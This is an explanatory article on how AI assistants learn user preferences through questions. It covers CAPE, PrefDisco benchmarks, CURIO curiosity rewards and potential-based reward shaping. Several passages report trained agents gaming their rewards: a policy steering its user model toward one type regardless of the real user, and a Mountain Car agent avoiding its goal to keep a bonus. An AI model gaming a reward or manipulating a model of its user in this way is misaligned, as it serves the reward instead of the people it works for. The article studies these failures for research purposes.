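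A small average gain can matter a lot to some users. The mean profile serves people with common preferences well, so people with unusual preferences have more to gain from questions. Xu and colleagues found a related trade-off with real respondents to an opinion survey. Adapting to the individual lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on answers where the person held the majority view, although the overall effect was positive.

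### When the choice of question matters

CAPE does almost as well with random questions as with questions chosen by a rule. On the judge's original 1 to 5 scale, the best rule beats random selection by 0.01 in each domain, while scores vary by 0.01 to 0.04 from trial to trial. In mathematics, random questions score slightly higher than two of the four more elaborate rules. The advantage of choosing questions well is clearer in the number needed, since five well-chosen questions do as well as six random ones.

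This is weak support for elaborate methods of choosing questions, at least in this setting. CAPE's own rule takes little computation, so it is worth using even to save one question. Many calls to a language model, or a long search over future conversations, would be harder to justify for the same benefit. Data on what other people prefer would probably bring a larger improvement.

In 20 Questions, by contrast, the choice made a large difference because the player must identify one exact target. CAPE needs only a profile close enough to guide a reply, and almost any answer improves its estimates of several criteria.

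Bose and colleagues expect the choice of questions to matter more when there are fewer questions, when some preferences are rare but important, or when the user model is weaker. *Forty Questions* (2026) supports the point about fewer questions, although its task is to identify language models, not people, from their one-word answers. With five questions, a selected set identified the right model 62.0% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a random set. With 25 questions, the rates were 97.1% and 92.7%.

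A weaker user model has a more complicated effect. Wang and colleagues used their persona model to predict how 17,692 real survey respondents answered five target questions, each with four possible answers. The system could ask up to 86 other questions. The table shows their results, converted to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the system gave to the correct answer. A uniform guess would score 25%.

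| How the system chose questions | After 5 | After 20 | After all 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 35.6% | 36.4% | 36.9% |
| Most informative next, given the answers so far | 36.1% | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| Same well-chosen list for everyone | 35.4% | 37.6% | 36.9% |

With real people, choosing each question based on earlier answers helped at first, but a fixed list of 20 questions did better than 20 adaptive ones, and better than asking all 86. With synthetic users generated from the personas, the adaptive rule stayed ahead until the system had asked every question, and asking every question gave the best predictions. Real people do not match the personas exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adaptive rule settles too early on the wrong personas and then chooses questions that refine that wrong guess, while a fixed list keeps covering varied subjects. A poor user model can therefore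 make the choice of questions more important and make the system worse at choosing them.

Overconfidence made the problem much worse. In one variant, the researchers gave each persona a single expected answer with 90% probability. With a fixed list of questions, the typical probability assigned to the correct answer fell from 36% after five questions to 23% after all 86, which is worse than guessing.

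### Correlations that a language model wrote

The CAPE experiments used generated profiles rather than profiles of real people. These follow *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), which generated personas with personality traits, demographics and areas of expertise, and then gave each persona preferences for each problem. CAPE therefore learned which preferences go together in generated profiles. If preferences follow more regular patterns in these profiles than in real people, inferring one preference from another will look easier than it is.

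To check part of the process, Li and colleagues had three human annotators judge which criteria were relevant in 20 scenarios. Agreement among the annotators was moderate. This tests whether a criterion suits a problem, but not whether people who want one thing also tend to want another.

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence because they used surveys answered by real people. Their model predicted opinions about medicine, science and risk partly from answers to 18 abstract statements about what the world is like. Knowing those answers raised accuracy by 2.0 points, so the connection between such distant subjects is real but weak.

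CAPE also depends on a list of criteria drawn up in advance, so it can infer a preference that nobody asked about only if that preference is on the list. Bose and colleagues leave the discovery of new criteria and the use of free-form questions to future work.

### Correlations that act as stereotypes

In the example of formal and casual users, 22% of the people who ask for definitions do not want a structured layout, but an assistant that relies on the correlation will give them one anyway. The errors always fall on people who differ from others with similar answers, so relying on a correlation that helps on average means stereotyping them. Bose and colleagues warn that correlations learned from a population may carry social biases. They recommend that systems disclose when a reply is based on an inference and let users correct it.

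A description of the user can change the substance of a reply, which can do more harm than an unwanted layout. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested a stored note that the user gets anxious easily, finds numbers and forms difficult, and needs gentle language. With this note, four of five models omitted critical information from answers on unrelated topics more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. In 75% to 94% of these omissions, the user had no sign that anything was missing. In three models, even a description with no request about how to reply raised the rate of missing information by 7 to 12 points.

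A careful system would detect when a user does not fit the pattern. CAPE's regression is poorly suited to this because its variance formula ignores how far earlier answers departed from the predictions, so repeated large errors need not increase its estimated uncertainty. Xu and colleagues propose measuring how well a person's answers fit the structure learned from everyone else, and asking more questions when the fit is poor. An assistant could also fall back on a more neutral reply. Li and colleagues found that 29% of attempts at personalisation matched the user's preferences worse than a generic reply did.

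### Preferences that change

An assistant can reasonably assume that a user's type stays the same over five questions, but the assumption is riskier when the assistant stores a profile and reuses it. Li and colleagues describe a user who wants technical terms while studying for an exam but plain language during her own medical emergency. Preferences can also fade with time. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced how preferences developed over a million real user interactions and classed 13% of the preferences as diminishing.

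An assistant that uses Bayes' rule and assumes a user's type is fixed will be slow to detect a change. Suppose it starts with even odds and hears three answers, each 90% reliable, that point to a formal user. It is then 99.9% confident that the user is formal. A new answer that points to a casual user lowers this only to 98.8%, because if the type can't change, the new answer is probably an error. If the assistant allowed a 10% chance that the user had changed in the meantime, the same answer would lower its confidence to about 50%, and it would make sense to ask again.

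Users often reveal a change only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning the next week's commute should no longer suggest the bicycle, even though the two messages do not contradict each other. The researchers built 400 such scenarios. For each one, they asked a model whether the old belief still held, made a request that wrongly assumed it did, and made another whose answer depended on the change. The best model passed 55.2% of these tests. Models often retrieved the new evidence but did not act on it.

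Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated recognising a suitable response from producing one. They first asked annotators to choose between replies in 500 dialogues. When a preference was well established, the annotators chose the reply that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When new evidence had overturned the preference, they chose such a reply only 6.2% of the time and split their other choices fairly evenly between replies that adopted the new preference, checked whether the old one still held, asked for more information, or offered several options.

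The researchers then tested eight models on conversations with simulated users. After a preference had changed, 52% of the models' replies still mainly acted on the old one. The models wrote a suitable kind of reply 47.9% of the time on average, and the best model, GPT-5.4, did so 68% of the time. Yet when the models only had to choose from four candidate replies, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 83.5% of the time. Their main difficulty was choosing the right strategy unprompted, since they carried it out on 95% of turns when the researchers told them which one to use.

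Giving the models a structured history of the user's preferences did not reliably solve this, and neither did asking them to reason about the preference before replying. Training on the strategies that people prefer helped more. Models gave fewer acceptable replies with unfamiliar personas and conversational styles, and this training reduced that drop by a third.

Better records may also help. *HabitusMem* (2026) argues that an assistant should store beliefs about the user, not just what the user said or did. If the assistant overwrites an old entry, it can't later tell whether the user's preference changed or the user merely withdrew it. If it keeps both entries, they contradict each other and it can't tell which is current.

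## Why ordinary training does not teach an assistant to ask

CAPE and BED-LLM ask questions because their designers built in a rule for asking. An ordinary assistant has no such rule, so it asks about a user's preferences only if training has made this likely. Existing models ask few questions even when prompted to, and training on whole conversations helps less than one might expect.

### What assistants do when told to ask

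Li and colleagues built PrefDisco, the source of CAPE's user profiles, to test existing models. They took 100 problems from each of ten established tests, ranging from competition mathematics to social reasoning, and paired each problem with ten of 100 generated personas, giving 10,000 scenarios. They then compared 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the problem. In the second, it also saw the user's full preference profile. In the third, it was told to find out the user's preferences first and had up to five turns with a simulated user who answered truthfully but volunteered nothing.

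On Li and colleagues' scale, 0 is the model's own generic reply and 100 is its reply with the full profile. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test, or 29%, the model scored below 0 after questioning the user. Each score is an average over a whole test, so the share of single conversations in which questioning made the reply worse may differ. The highest score was 40. Li and colleagues suspect that models over-correct, changing parts of the reply that already suited the user.

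The models asked about one and a half questions on average. Asking more questions correlated with better alignment (0.445), but when Li and colleagues made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, the extra questions improved alignment in social and common-sense reasoning and worsened it in mathematics and science. Accuracy also fell, from 65.2% when models saw only the problem to 61.8% when they also had the profile and 60.1% after asking. Two thirds of the loss appeared without any dialogue, so most of it seems to come from tailoring the reply rather than from asking.

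A second benchmark, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), requires the assistant to ask the user one question at every turn. The tasks are 20 Questions, answering a request from a user with one to three hidden preferences, and summarising a text for a user with two or three. Four small models served as the assistant, and GPT-4o served as both the user and the judge. After each turn the assistant drafted an answer, and the conversation ended once a draft satisfied every preference.

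Tsaknakis and colleagues report success rates from 32% to 98%, though some individual combinations of model and topic fell lower. Topic made a large difference. With three hidden preferences and ten turns, the assistants satisfied 87% to 93% of users who asked about medical care, but only 17% to 50% of those who wanted help with shopping. Each topic had only ten users. The order of questions also mattered. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and had the answer by the third turn. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, then regions of India, then the dishes of one region, and didn't reach dietary restrictions until the fifth turn.

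A variant of the summarising task gave the simulated user more initiative by letting it comment on each draft instead of answering the question. Average success across two models and three kinds of text rose from 73% to 95%. The models could evidently write most of these summaries once they knew what the user wanted, but part of the gain may have come because correcting a draft is easier than stating a preference in advance. The absolute figures are also rough, since the judge followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations in a check on the question-answering task.

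Newer models have replaced all of these, and the evidence on their successors is thinner and less direct. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 16 frontier and open-weight models at 624 points in dialogues where an assistant could do more than the user had asked for. In its "recovery" category, no model passed more than 37% of the time, and the results did not follow the models' scores on six standard tests of reasoning and coding. The benchmark covers initiative in general, but it suggests that stronger reasoning may not make a model more likely to ask questions.

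### One reward for a whole conversation

When developers train an assistant on whole conversations, the extrinsic reward (the reward for the task) arrives only at the end. Wan and colleagues give this as one of two reasons such training fails to produce good questions.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, runs several conversations from the same starting point, compares their final rewards, and makes the assistant's utterances from the better conversations more likely and those from the worse ones less likely. If a good conversation contained one useful question and four useless ones, all five become more likely. The useless questions will also turn up in bad conversations, so the error eventually averages out, but this takes many conversations, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

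Some training methods, including Wan and colleagues' baseline, add a second network that estimates at each turn how well the conversation is going, and use it to spread the final reward over the turns. But the network learns from the same final rewards, so early in training its estimates don't distinguish useful questions from useless ones either.

In Wan and colleagues' exercise-recommendation task, training on the final reward raised the share of correct recommendations from 54% to 68.5%, measured over 200 conversations. The questions improved much less. Only five of the user's 20 attributes affect the recommendation, yet the trained model still asked about irrelevant ones such as name and hobbies. Its results also became much better for users it had trained with than for new ones. The researchers suspect that it had memorised links between superficial details and particular recommendations,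 which would explain why asking for a name could seem useful.

### Serving the majority without asking

Wan and colleagues' other reason is that some types of user are more common than others. A policy that suits the largest group already gets a fair reward, so training can settle on it. Such a policy is a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves it, although a very different policy would do better.

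In the back-pain example, three quarters of the users are patients, so an assistant that always gives the plain answer earns 0.75 on average. An assistant that asks about clinical training and gives the technical answer only after a "yes" earns 0.90 if replies are right 90% of the time. To get from the first policy to the second, the assistant has to start both asking and acting on the reply.

The assistant gains only if it both asks the question and switches from the plain answer to the technical one when the user says "yes". About 30% of users say "yes", and for them the technical answer is right 75% of the time and the plain one 25%, so asking every time and switching after every "yes" adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the average score. Early in training, the assistant might ask in 1% of conversations and switch after 1% of the "yes" replies. The gain is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.000015, far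 too small to notice among the random differences between conversations. If each question also carries a penalty of 0.05, asking lowers the average score by almost 0.0005. With that penalty, asking raises the score only once the assistant switches after more than a third of the "yes" replies.

Training may even move the policy in the wrong direction. As long as the assistant doesn't ask, a technical answer suits only a quarter of its users, so the algorithm makes technical answers rarer, even though the assistant would need them if it asked and the user said "yes".

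### Questions are useless until the answers are used

In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) describe this circular dependence in general terms. Their example is a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Finding the ingredients earns a reward only if the robot can cook with them, and the robot can learn to cook only if it has found them. At first it does both badly. If it happens to search well but then ruins the meal, the reward is low, and training makes the good search less likely.

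Liu and colleagues isolate the effect in a very small problem. An agent takes one action to explore and then another to earn a reward. One of the exploratory actions reveals which task the agent is facing, and each task has only one action that earns a reward, so the agent should always start with the revealing action. But an agent that learns only from the final reward gives that action a low rating at first, because it doesn't yet know how to use the information. It then seldom tries the action again, so it gets few chances to learn. For a more general version of this problem, Liu and colleagues prove that learning to explore separately from learning to use the information can reduce the practice needed by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

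A larger experiment had a similar result. An agent had to reach one of four places on a grid, and could walk or take a bus. The bus destinations changed from problem to problem, but the agent had a free round to explore, and in one version a map showed the destinations. Agents trained with two established methods that learn from the final reward ignored the map and walked, doing no better than an agent that never explored. A third method reached the same level more slowly.

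DREAM, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, learned to read the map and then took the right bus. Each training problem has an identifying label. One policy learns to act well given the label, under a penalty for keeping any information that it doesn't need. A second policy is rewarded for exploring in ways that recover the information the first one kept, so its reward no longer depends on whether its discoveries lead to success. Simulated users make it possible to separate exploring from acting in dialogue too, since the researcher has each user's true profile.

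A language model has an advantage over the robot because it can adapt a reply to a stated preference before this training begins. The 95% success with users who commented on drafts is evidence of that. The circularity is therefore weaker in dialogue, but it remains. Tsaknakis and colleagues found that the most common errors came after the assistant had discovered a preference, when it neglected or contradicted the preference later in the conversation or applied it only in part. An assistant that makes these errors gets less reward for good questions than it would if it used the answers well.

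### Searching for five useful questions

Wan and colleagues reduce a conversation to choosing questions from a fixed list, some useful and some not, to show how much a late reward can slow learning. In the harsher version, the assistant earns a reward of 1 if it has asked every useful question and 0 otherwise.

The exercise task suggests suitable numbers: 20 possible questions, five of them useful, and five turns before the recommendation. There are

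20! / (5! × 15!) = 15,504

ways to choose five questions from 20, and only one of them earns the reward. Every other set earns 0, including sets that contain four of the five useful questions, so a failure says almost nothing about what to try next. An assistant that never tried the same set twice would need about 7,750 conversations on average to find the right one.

If a signal after each question showed whether it was useful, the assistant could try the whole list in four conversations of five questions each, then ask exactly the right ones in the fifth. A per-turn curiosity reward is meant to provide such a signal.

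The contrast comes as much from the all-or-nothing reward as from the delay. Wan and colleagues also describe a milder version in which the final reward is the number of useful questions asked, plus some noise. Without the noise, 20 well-chosen conversations would be enough, because they give 20 equations for 20 unknowns. Noise would raise that number, but this version would still not require searching through thousands of sets. Partial credit at the end is therefore nearly as good as an immediate signal in this setting, and many real rewards give partial credit.

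The model also ignores the order of the questions and treats replies as fixed, so the assistant has no reason to let one answer guide the next question. Order matters in the actual exercise task. If a user has an injury, the assistant only needs to know whether the user prefers to be outdoors to choose between walking in a park and yoga or tai chi at home. Unlike the assistant in the model, a language model also starts with some knowledge. It is more likely to ask a prospective runner about injuries than about pets, which shortens the search before training starts. The model's immediate signal, however, is perfect. A real one depends on a user model that can be wrong, and it could miss questions that are useful only in combination, like the two in the hotel example.

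### How the difficulty grows

Bose and colleagues make a more general argument about the cost of learning from a final reward. With C criteria and T questions, an assistant can ask

C × (C − 1) × … × (C − T + 1)

different sequences of questions. For 20 criteria and five questions that is 1,860,480. They argue that a learner with no other feedback must try a substantial fraction of these sequences, so that the practice it needs grows exponentially with T.

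Learning which preferences go together is easier, because every entry in a complete profile is a piece of data in its own right. If the population consists of K types and each criterion has up to V possible values, then the number of profiles needed for estimates with error ε grows roughly as

K × C × V / ε²

The formula does not include T because the profiles are complete no matter how many questions the assistant later asks. Collecting a profile may take up to C questions, which multiplies the total by C, but the growth is still polynomial.

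The comparison assumes that someone can obtain complete profiles and that a limited number of types (or, in another version, a linear model) describes the population. The polynomial half rests on standard statistical results. The exponential half is weaker because it assumes each sequence must be tried separately, whereas a language model that learns to avoid a useless question in one conversation will tend to avoid it in others. The order of five questions also often makes no difference to the final profile, and ignoring order reduces the 1,860,480 sequences to the 15,504 sets in the previous example. The argument gives a good reason to expect difficulty, but does not prove that every method must have it.

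Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, did prove a lower bound, for a decision process in which chance selects one of M hidden types at the start of each episode. An episode corresponds to a conversation, and the type stays fixed until it ends. With S states and A actions, there are cases in which any learner needs at least on the order of

(SA / M)^M / ε²

episodes to come within ε of the best possible reward. If S × A is 100, the numerator is 2,500 for two types and 3.2 million for five.

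The proof uses a case that works like a combination lock. Only one sequence of M actions is rewarded, and only for one of the types. Wrong sequences give no reward and reveal nothing. Conversation is easier, since even a badly chosen question usually gets an informative reply. The bound also grows with the number of types. When that number is fixed, the bound does not imply exponential growth in the length of the episode, so it does not directly support the claim about T.

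More encouragingly, the same paper shows that if the learner is told the true type at the end of each episode, the amount of practice it needs grows only polynomially, whatever the types are like. The learner still has to act without knowing the type, but afterwards it can assign the experience to the correct type. In a small simulation with seven types, a learner that was told the type after each episode reached the best policy, while one that had to infer the types from a poor initial model got stuck with a worse policy. Kwon and colleagues also prove that the learner can infer the type instead of being told it if the types behave differently enough in every situation and the learner starts with a good model of each.

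These results cover problems with a modest number of states, and open-ended dialogue has far too many to list. They still suggest that ordinary training wastes information about a simulated user's type. The type is known, but a method that learns only from the final reward uses it just once, to calculate that one number.

### A trained model that asks everyone the same questions

Bose and colleagues tested such a method against CAPE. They trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B to ask five questions and then write a preference profile. GPT-4.1 used the profile to answer the user's question, and the only reward was how well that answer matched the user's true preferences. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared eight conversations at a time.

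They also measured adaptivity, which is how often two users get different next questions when their conversations differ only in their answer to the last question. The table compares the results with those of the same model without the training. Alignment is on the scale used for CAPE, where 100 means full knowledge of the profile.

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
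| Alignment, population average (no questions) | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Alignment, untrained model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Alignment, trained model | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Adaptivity, untrained model | 17.3% | 29.1% | 28.7% | 22.4% |
| Adaptivity, trained model | 21.4% | 0% | 27.8% | 21.6% |
| Adaptivity, CAPE | 49.2% | 39.4% | 61.8% | 43.3% |

Training greatly improved alignment but barely improved adaptivity. In mathematics, the model stopped adapting and asked every user the same list of questions, yet this was the only domain where it beat the population average. Bose and colleagues conclude that the model learned what most users want, which is again the majority optimum. Their comparison between domains supports this. The trained model did best in medicine and mathematics, where different problems share more of their criteria, and worst in common sense, where problems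 share few criteria and a memorised list is less useful.

Mathematics was the only domain where training on the final reward removed the model's ability to adapt. In the other three, the untrained model was about as rigid as the trained one, so the training failed to teach a skill that the model lacked from the start.

Bose and colleagues also followed eight users with different preferences through one medical problem. The trained model opened with the same three questions for all of them, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. According to the listed profiles, only one of the eight cared about any of these. The example shows a poor choice of questions, since users replied to four of the five in each conversation that they had no strong preference. It is weaker evidence of rigidity than the adaptivity scores, because any system with a fixed rule will ask every new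 user the same first question, and it has no reason to vary the second if they all give that reply. The earlier example of the two users who asked why someone might walk to work is a clearer case of rigidity, because they gave opposite answers about tone and the trained model still asked them the same questions.

High adaptivity does not guarantee good questions either. In mathematics, CollabLLM, which other researchers trained to be interactive in general, changed its next question 44.3% of the time, more often than CAPE, but its alignment was only 26.4. It moved between broad topics, such as the user's background and preferred way of learning, without asking about the criteria the user cared about.

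Bose and colleagues attribute the trained model's failure to the difficulty of assigning credit from a single final reward. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate this cause from the influence of the majority. The circular dependence probably mattered less, because GPT-4.1 could use a good profile from the start of training. The result comes from one small model and one algorithm, so a larger model or a different training method might do better.

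Bose and colleagues point out another limit of the comparison with CAPE. CAPE learned about users from complete profiles, with a separate label for each preference, while the language model had to learn what users are like and what to ask them at the same time. A cleaner test would give both systems the same fixed user model, reward the language model at every turn, and train it only to choose questions. They did not run this test, so reinforcement learning might still teach a model to choose questions well if the model did not also have to learn the structure of people's preferences from a single reward per conversation.

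## Rewarding an assistant for learning about its user

A curiosity reward can use a simulated user's true type at every turn of a conversation, rather than only once at the end. A user model estimates the type from the conversation so far, and the assistant earns extra reward when the estimate becomes more accurate. In simulation, this has improved recommendations considerably. The method's designers also cite a theorem that such a bonus, in the right form, leaves the best policy unchanged, but the theorem needs an extra condition for conversations of finite length.

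### From unknown environments to unknown users

Researchers rewarded agents for learning before they applied the idea to chatbots. In 2016, Houthooft and colleagues introduced VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), a method for agents that seldom receive reward from their task. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible rules for how its environment responds to its actions. When the result of an action shifts this distribution, the agent earns a bonus that grows with the size of the shift. The bonus shrinks as the agent learns about its environment, because familiar actions change the distribution less.

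In *Curiosity-driven Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, Wesselmann, Wu and Gašić used a curiosity bonus to train a dialogue manager, the component that tracks the system's beliefs and selects its next action. A network predicted the next belief, and the bonus grew with the square of the prediction error. The bonus was meant to replace random trial and error with a search for unfamiliar situations. The results were preliminary and came from a single training run in the simplest available environment.

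Prediction error is a poor measure of what a system learns about its user. If a user answers at random, the system can never predict the answers, so a bonus based on prediction error would keep rewarding questions that reveal nothing. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes the standard example, an agent that gets stuck watching a "noisy TV" that flips channels at random.

Wan and colleagues proposed CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective) in April 2025, and their paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. CURIO treats the user as the environment to be learned and bases the bonus on the belief about the user's type. VIME's agent explores one environment throughout training and keeps what it learns about it, whereas CURIO's assistant meets a new user in each conversation. The assistant carries over only its skill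 at learning about users, so there is always something new to learn and the bonus remains available.

### One training conversation

CURIO uses four language models: the policy, a user simulator, a user model and a reward model. A training conversation repeats the first four of these steps at every turn:

1. The policy writes an utterance.
2. The user simulator, which has a profile that the policy cannot see, replies.
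3. The user model reads the conversation so far and gives a probability for each possible type.
4. The system calculates the intrinsic reward for the turn from this belief. Depending on the version, it also uses the previous belief, the user's true type, or both.
5. After the last turn, the reward model scores the whole conversation, which gives the extrinsic reward.

Training adjusts the policy to raise a weighted sum of the two rewards,

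total = Σ γᵗ (w_ext R_t + w_int r_t)

where R_t is the extrinsic reward, which is zero until the last turn, and r_t is the intrinsic reward for turn t. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights w_ext and w_int determine how much of one reward the policy should give up to gain some of the other. After training, the policy works from the conversation alone, without the user model or the reward model.

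The intrinsic reward helps to credit the right questions within a conversation, because the belief about the user's type changes after a useful question and barely changes after a useless one. This depends on the user model correctly extracting what the user's reply reveals.

### Six intrinsic rewards

Wan and colleagues compare six formulas for the intrinsic reward. The table applies them to the back-pain example, where the assistant asks about clinical training and initially gives a probability of 0.25 that the user is a clinician. A "yes" raises this to 0.75. The therapist's "yes" is correct, so the probability of the true type rises from 0.25 to 0.75, while the patient's "yes" is a mistake, so it falls from 0.75 to 0.25. In the table, b is the belief before the reply, b′ is the belief after it, and u* is the true type. The figures use a discount factor of 1 and leave out constant offsets.

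| Reward for the turn | Formula | Therapist says "yes" | Patient says "yes" by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy | b′(u*) − b(u*) | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Rise in log accuracy | log₂ b′(u*) − log₂ b(u*) | +1.58 | −1.58 |
| Fall in entropy | H(b) − H(b′) | 0 | 0 |
| Level of accuracy | b′(u*) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Level of certainty | −H(b′) | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Size of the shift | Σ b′(u) log₂ (b′(u) / b(u)) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

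The first three formulas reward the assistant if the belief improves and penalize it if the belief gets worse. The two "level" formulas reward the state of the belief at every turn, whether or not it changed. The last formula, which VIME uses, rewards any change in the belief, for better or worse, and is never negative.

The three accuracy formulas are *grounded rewards* because they compare the belief with the user's true type. The other three give both replies in the table the same reward, although one reply made the user model more accurate and the other made it less accurate.

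If the user model follows Bayes' rule exactly, this difference disappears on average. Over all users and replies in the example, the rise in log accuracy, the fall in entropy and the size of the shift each average 0.41 bits, which is the question's expected information gain. The three averages differ when the user model makes errors or the policy learns to influence it. In the CURIO experiments, Wan and colleagues found that a policy trained with entropy-based rewards could learn to steer the user model towards one type, whatever the user's real preference.

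Accuracy and log accuracy also reward different improvements. Raising the probability of the true type from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.09 to accuracy and 3.32 bits to log accuracy. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.40 to accuracy and 0.85 bits to log accuracy. Log accuracy therefore rewards the assistant most for correcting a confident error, and penalises it heavily if the user model becomes confident of the wrong type.

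Rewarding the level of accuracy at each turn encourages the assistant to learn about the user early. Suppose one question raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 in a five-turn conversation with no discounting. The rewards total 4.5 if the assistant asks it on the first turn and 2.9 if it asks on the last. Rewarding increases in accuracy instead gives a total of 0.4 in both cases.

Any of the grounded rewards can help an assistant that has settled on serving the majority. In the back-pain example, an assistant that asked in 1% of conversations and used 1% of the "yes" replies gained only 0.000015 in average task reward. The question raises accuracy by 0.21 on average, so at equal weights, asking it in 1% of conversations earns about 0.002 in intrinsic reward, roughly 140 times as much. If asking carries a penalty of 0.05, an intrinsic weight of about a quarter of the extrinsic weight offsets it.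 The assistant gets this reward before it has learned to act on the answer, so learning to ask no longer depends on already using the answers.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

An extra reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. Lidayan and colleagues show this in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must build momentum in a valley to reach a flag on a hill. The car loses a point at every time step until it arrives. When the researchers added a reward for being far from the bottom of the valley, the car climbed higher early in training, but it then learned to avoid the flag because reaching it would end the extra reward.

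Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer first gives every state a score, called its potential Φ. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based reward shaping gives an agent a bonus for moving to a better state and takes the bonus away if the agent moves back, so going in circles earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, and that no other kind of added reward for transitions can guarantee the same in every environment.

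In a dialogue, the user's type is hidden, so the potential has to depend on the assistant's belief about it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) proposed this approach for planning under uncertainty. In its test, an agent on a grid could inspect rocks of unknown quality. It earned 10 points for sampling a good rock, lost 10 for sampling a bad one, and earned 10 for leaving the grid. An agent that planned only a few steps ahead tended to leave at once for the certain 10 points, much as an assistant may answer instead of asking. A potential that favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving led to much higher scores under the original rules.

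CURIO's first three rewards have this form, with the belief's accuracy, log accuracy, and negative entropy as their potentials. When γ is below 1, the bonus must include γ, because the plain difference Φ(b′) − Φ(b) no longer cancels properly. The two accuracy potentials also depend on the user's true type, which the assistant cannot see, but this does not affect the cancellation.

To see why, write out the discounted bonuses for a conversation with three turns, where b₀ is the initial belief:

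- First turn: γΦ(b₁) − Φ(b₀)
- Second turn: γ²Φ(b₂) − γΦ(b₁)
- Third turn: γ³Φ(b₃) − γ²Φ(b₂)

The terms for b₁ and b₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain, and for a conversation with T turns the total is

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(b_{t+1}) − Φ(b_t)] = γᵀΦ(b_T) − Φ(b₀)

This is a telescoping sum. The initial belief is fixed before the assistant says anything, so the assistant cannot influence Φ(b₀). If the conversation never ended, γ were below 1 and the potential were bounded, γᵀΦ(b_T) would shrink to zero. Every policy's total would then change by the same amount, so the best policy would not change.

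Wan and colleagues rely on this result. They write that the potential-based rewards do not change which policy is optimal, and hypothesise that they just make it easier to learn.

### The last turn

Real conversations end after a few turns, when γᵀΦ(b_T) has hardly shrunk. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this leftover term can change the best policy. In his example, an agent chooses between a final state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.1.

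Setting the potential to zero wherever the episode stops fixes this problem. The last bonus then cancels the bonuses the agent has accumulated, leaving only −Φ(b₀).

The same problem can arise in a dialogue. Suppose the assistant has one turn left, and the user model gives the true type a probability of 0.5. The assistant can add a worked example, which earns a task reward of 0.1, or ask a question that raises the probability to 0.9 but comes too late to earn any task reward. With equal weights and no discounting, the question earns 0.4 in total and the example 0.1, so the assistant should ask. If the final potential is set to zero, the bonus is −0.5 for both actions, and the example is better, as it was under the task reward alone.

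CURIO's published method doesn't include this correction. Wan and colleagues set the *value* of the state after the last turn to zero, but that only says that no further reward follows. Grześ treats the value and the potential of a final state as separate quantities, and both have to be zero. As the method stands, its potential-based rewards change the objective to

task reward + (w_int / w_ext) × final knowledge of the user

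apart from constants and discounting. An assistant trained this way should give up some task reward to know the user better at the end, even if nobody will use that knowledge.

Lidayan and colleagues proved that, for a horizon of k steps, the loss in true reward is at most 2γᵏ times the largest magnitude of the potential. This bound is small when k is large, but with accuracy as the potential, equal weights, a discount factor of 0.99 and five turns, it is 1.9. If the task reward only ranges from 0 to 1, that guarantees nothing. Because accuracy is never negative, the bound can be tightened to 0.95, which is still almost the whole range. A smaller intrinsic weight lowers the bound in proportion.

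If the final potential is set to zero, the bonuses from any turn t onwards add up to −Φ(b_t), no matter what the assistant says next. An algorithm that scores each utterance by the sum of all the rewards that follow it would learn nothing from the bonuses about what to say, although they might reduce the noise. The bonuses can speed up learning if the algorithm also uses a second network to estimate future rewards, because they work like a better initial guess for that network. Some of the benefit of a curiosity reward may therefore come from a nonzero final potential, which breaks the guarantee.

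### When a curiosity bonus is safe

Lidayan and colleagues extend shaping to agents that are still learning about their surroundings. Their potential can depend on everything the agent has observed, so it can score what the agent knows as well as where it is. They treat learning as a decision problem in which the agent faces an unknown environment drawn from a known range of possibilities. CURIO fits this description if we treat each user as a new environment and the policy as the strategy for learning about it.

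For this setting, they proved that a potential-based bonus is safe when the horizon is unlimited, and that no other form is safe in every problem. They tested the idea on pairs of slot machines, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The agent had ten pulls to identify the better machine and profit from it. As a hint, the researchers used the number of pulls on whichever machine paid out first. When they added this number to the reward at each step, the trained agent stuck with the first winner, even when it was the worse machine. When they used the number as a potential, the agent learned faster than without the hint and still reached the best strategy.

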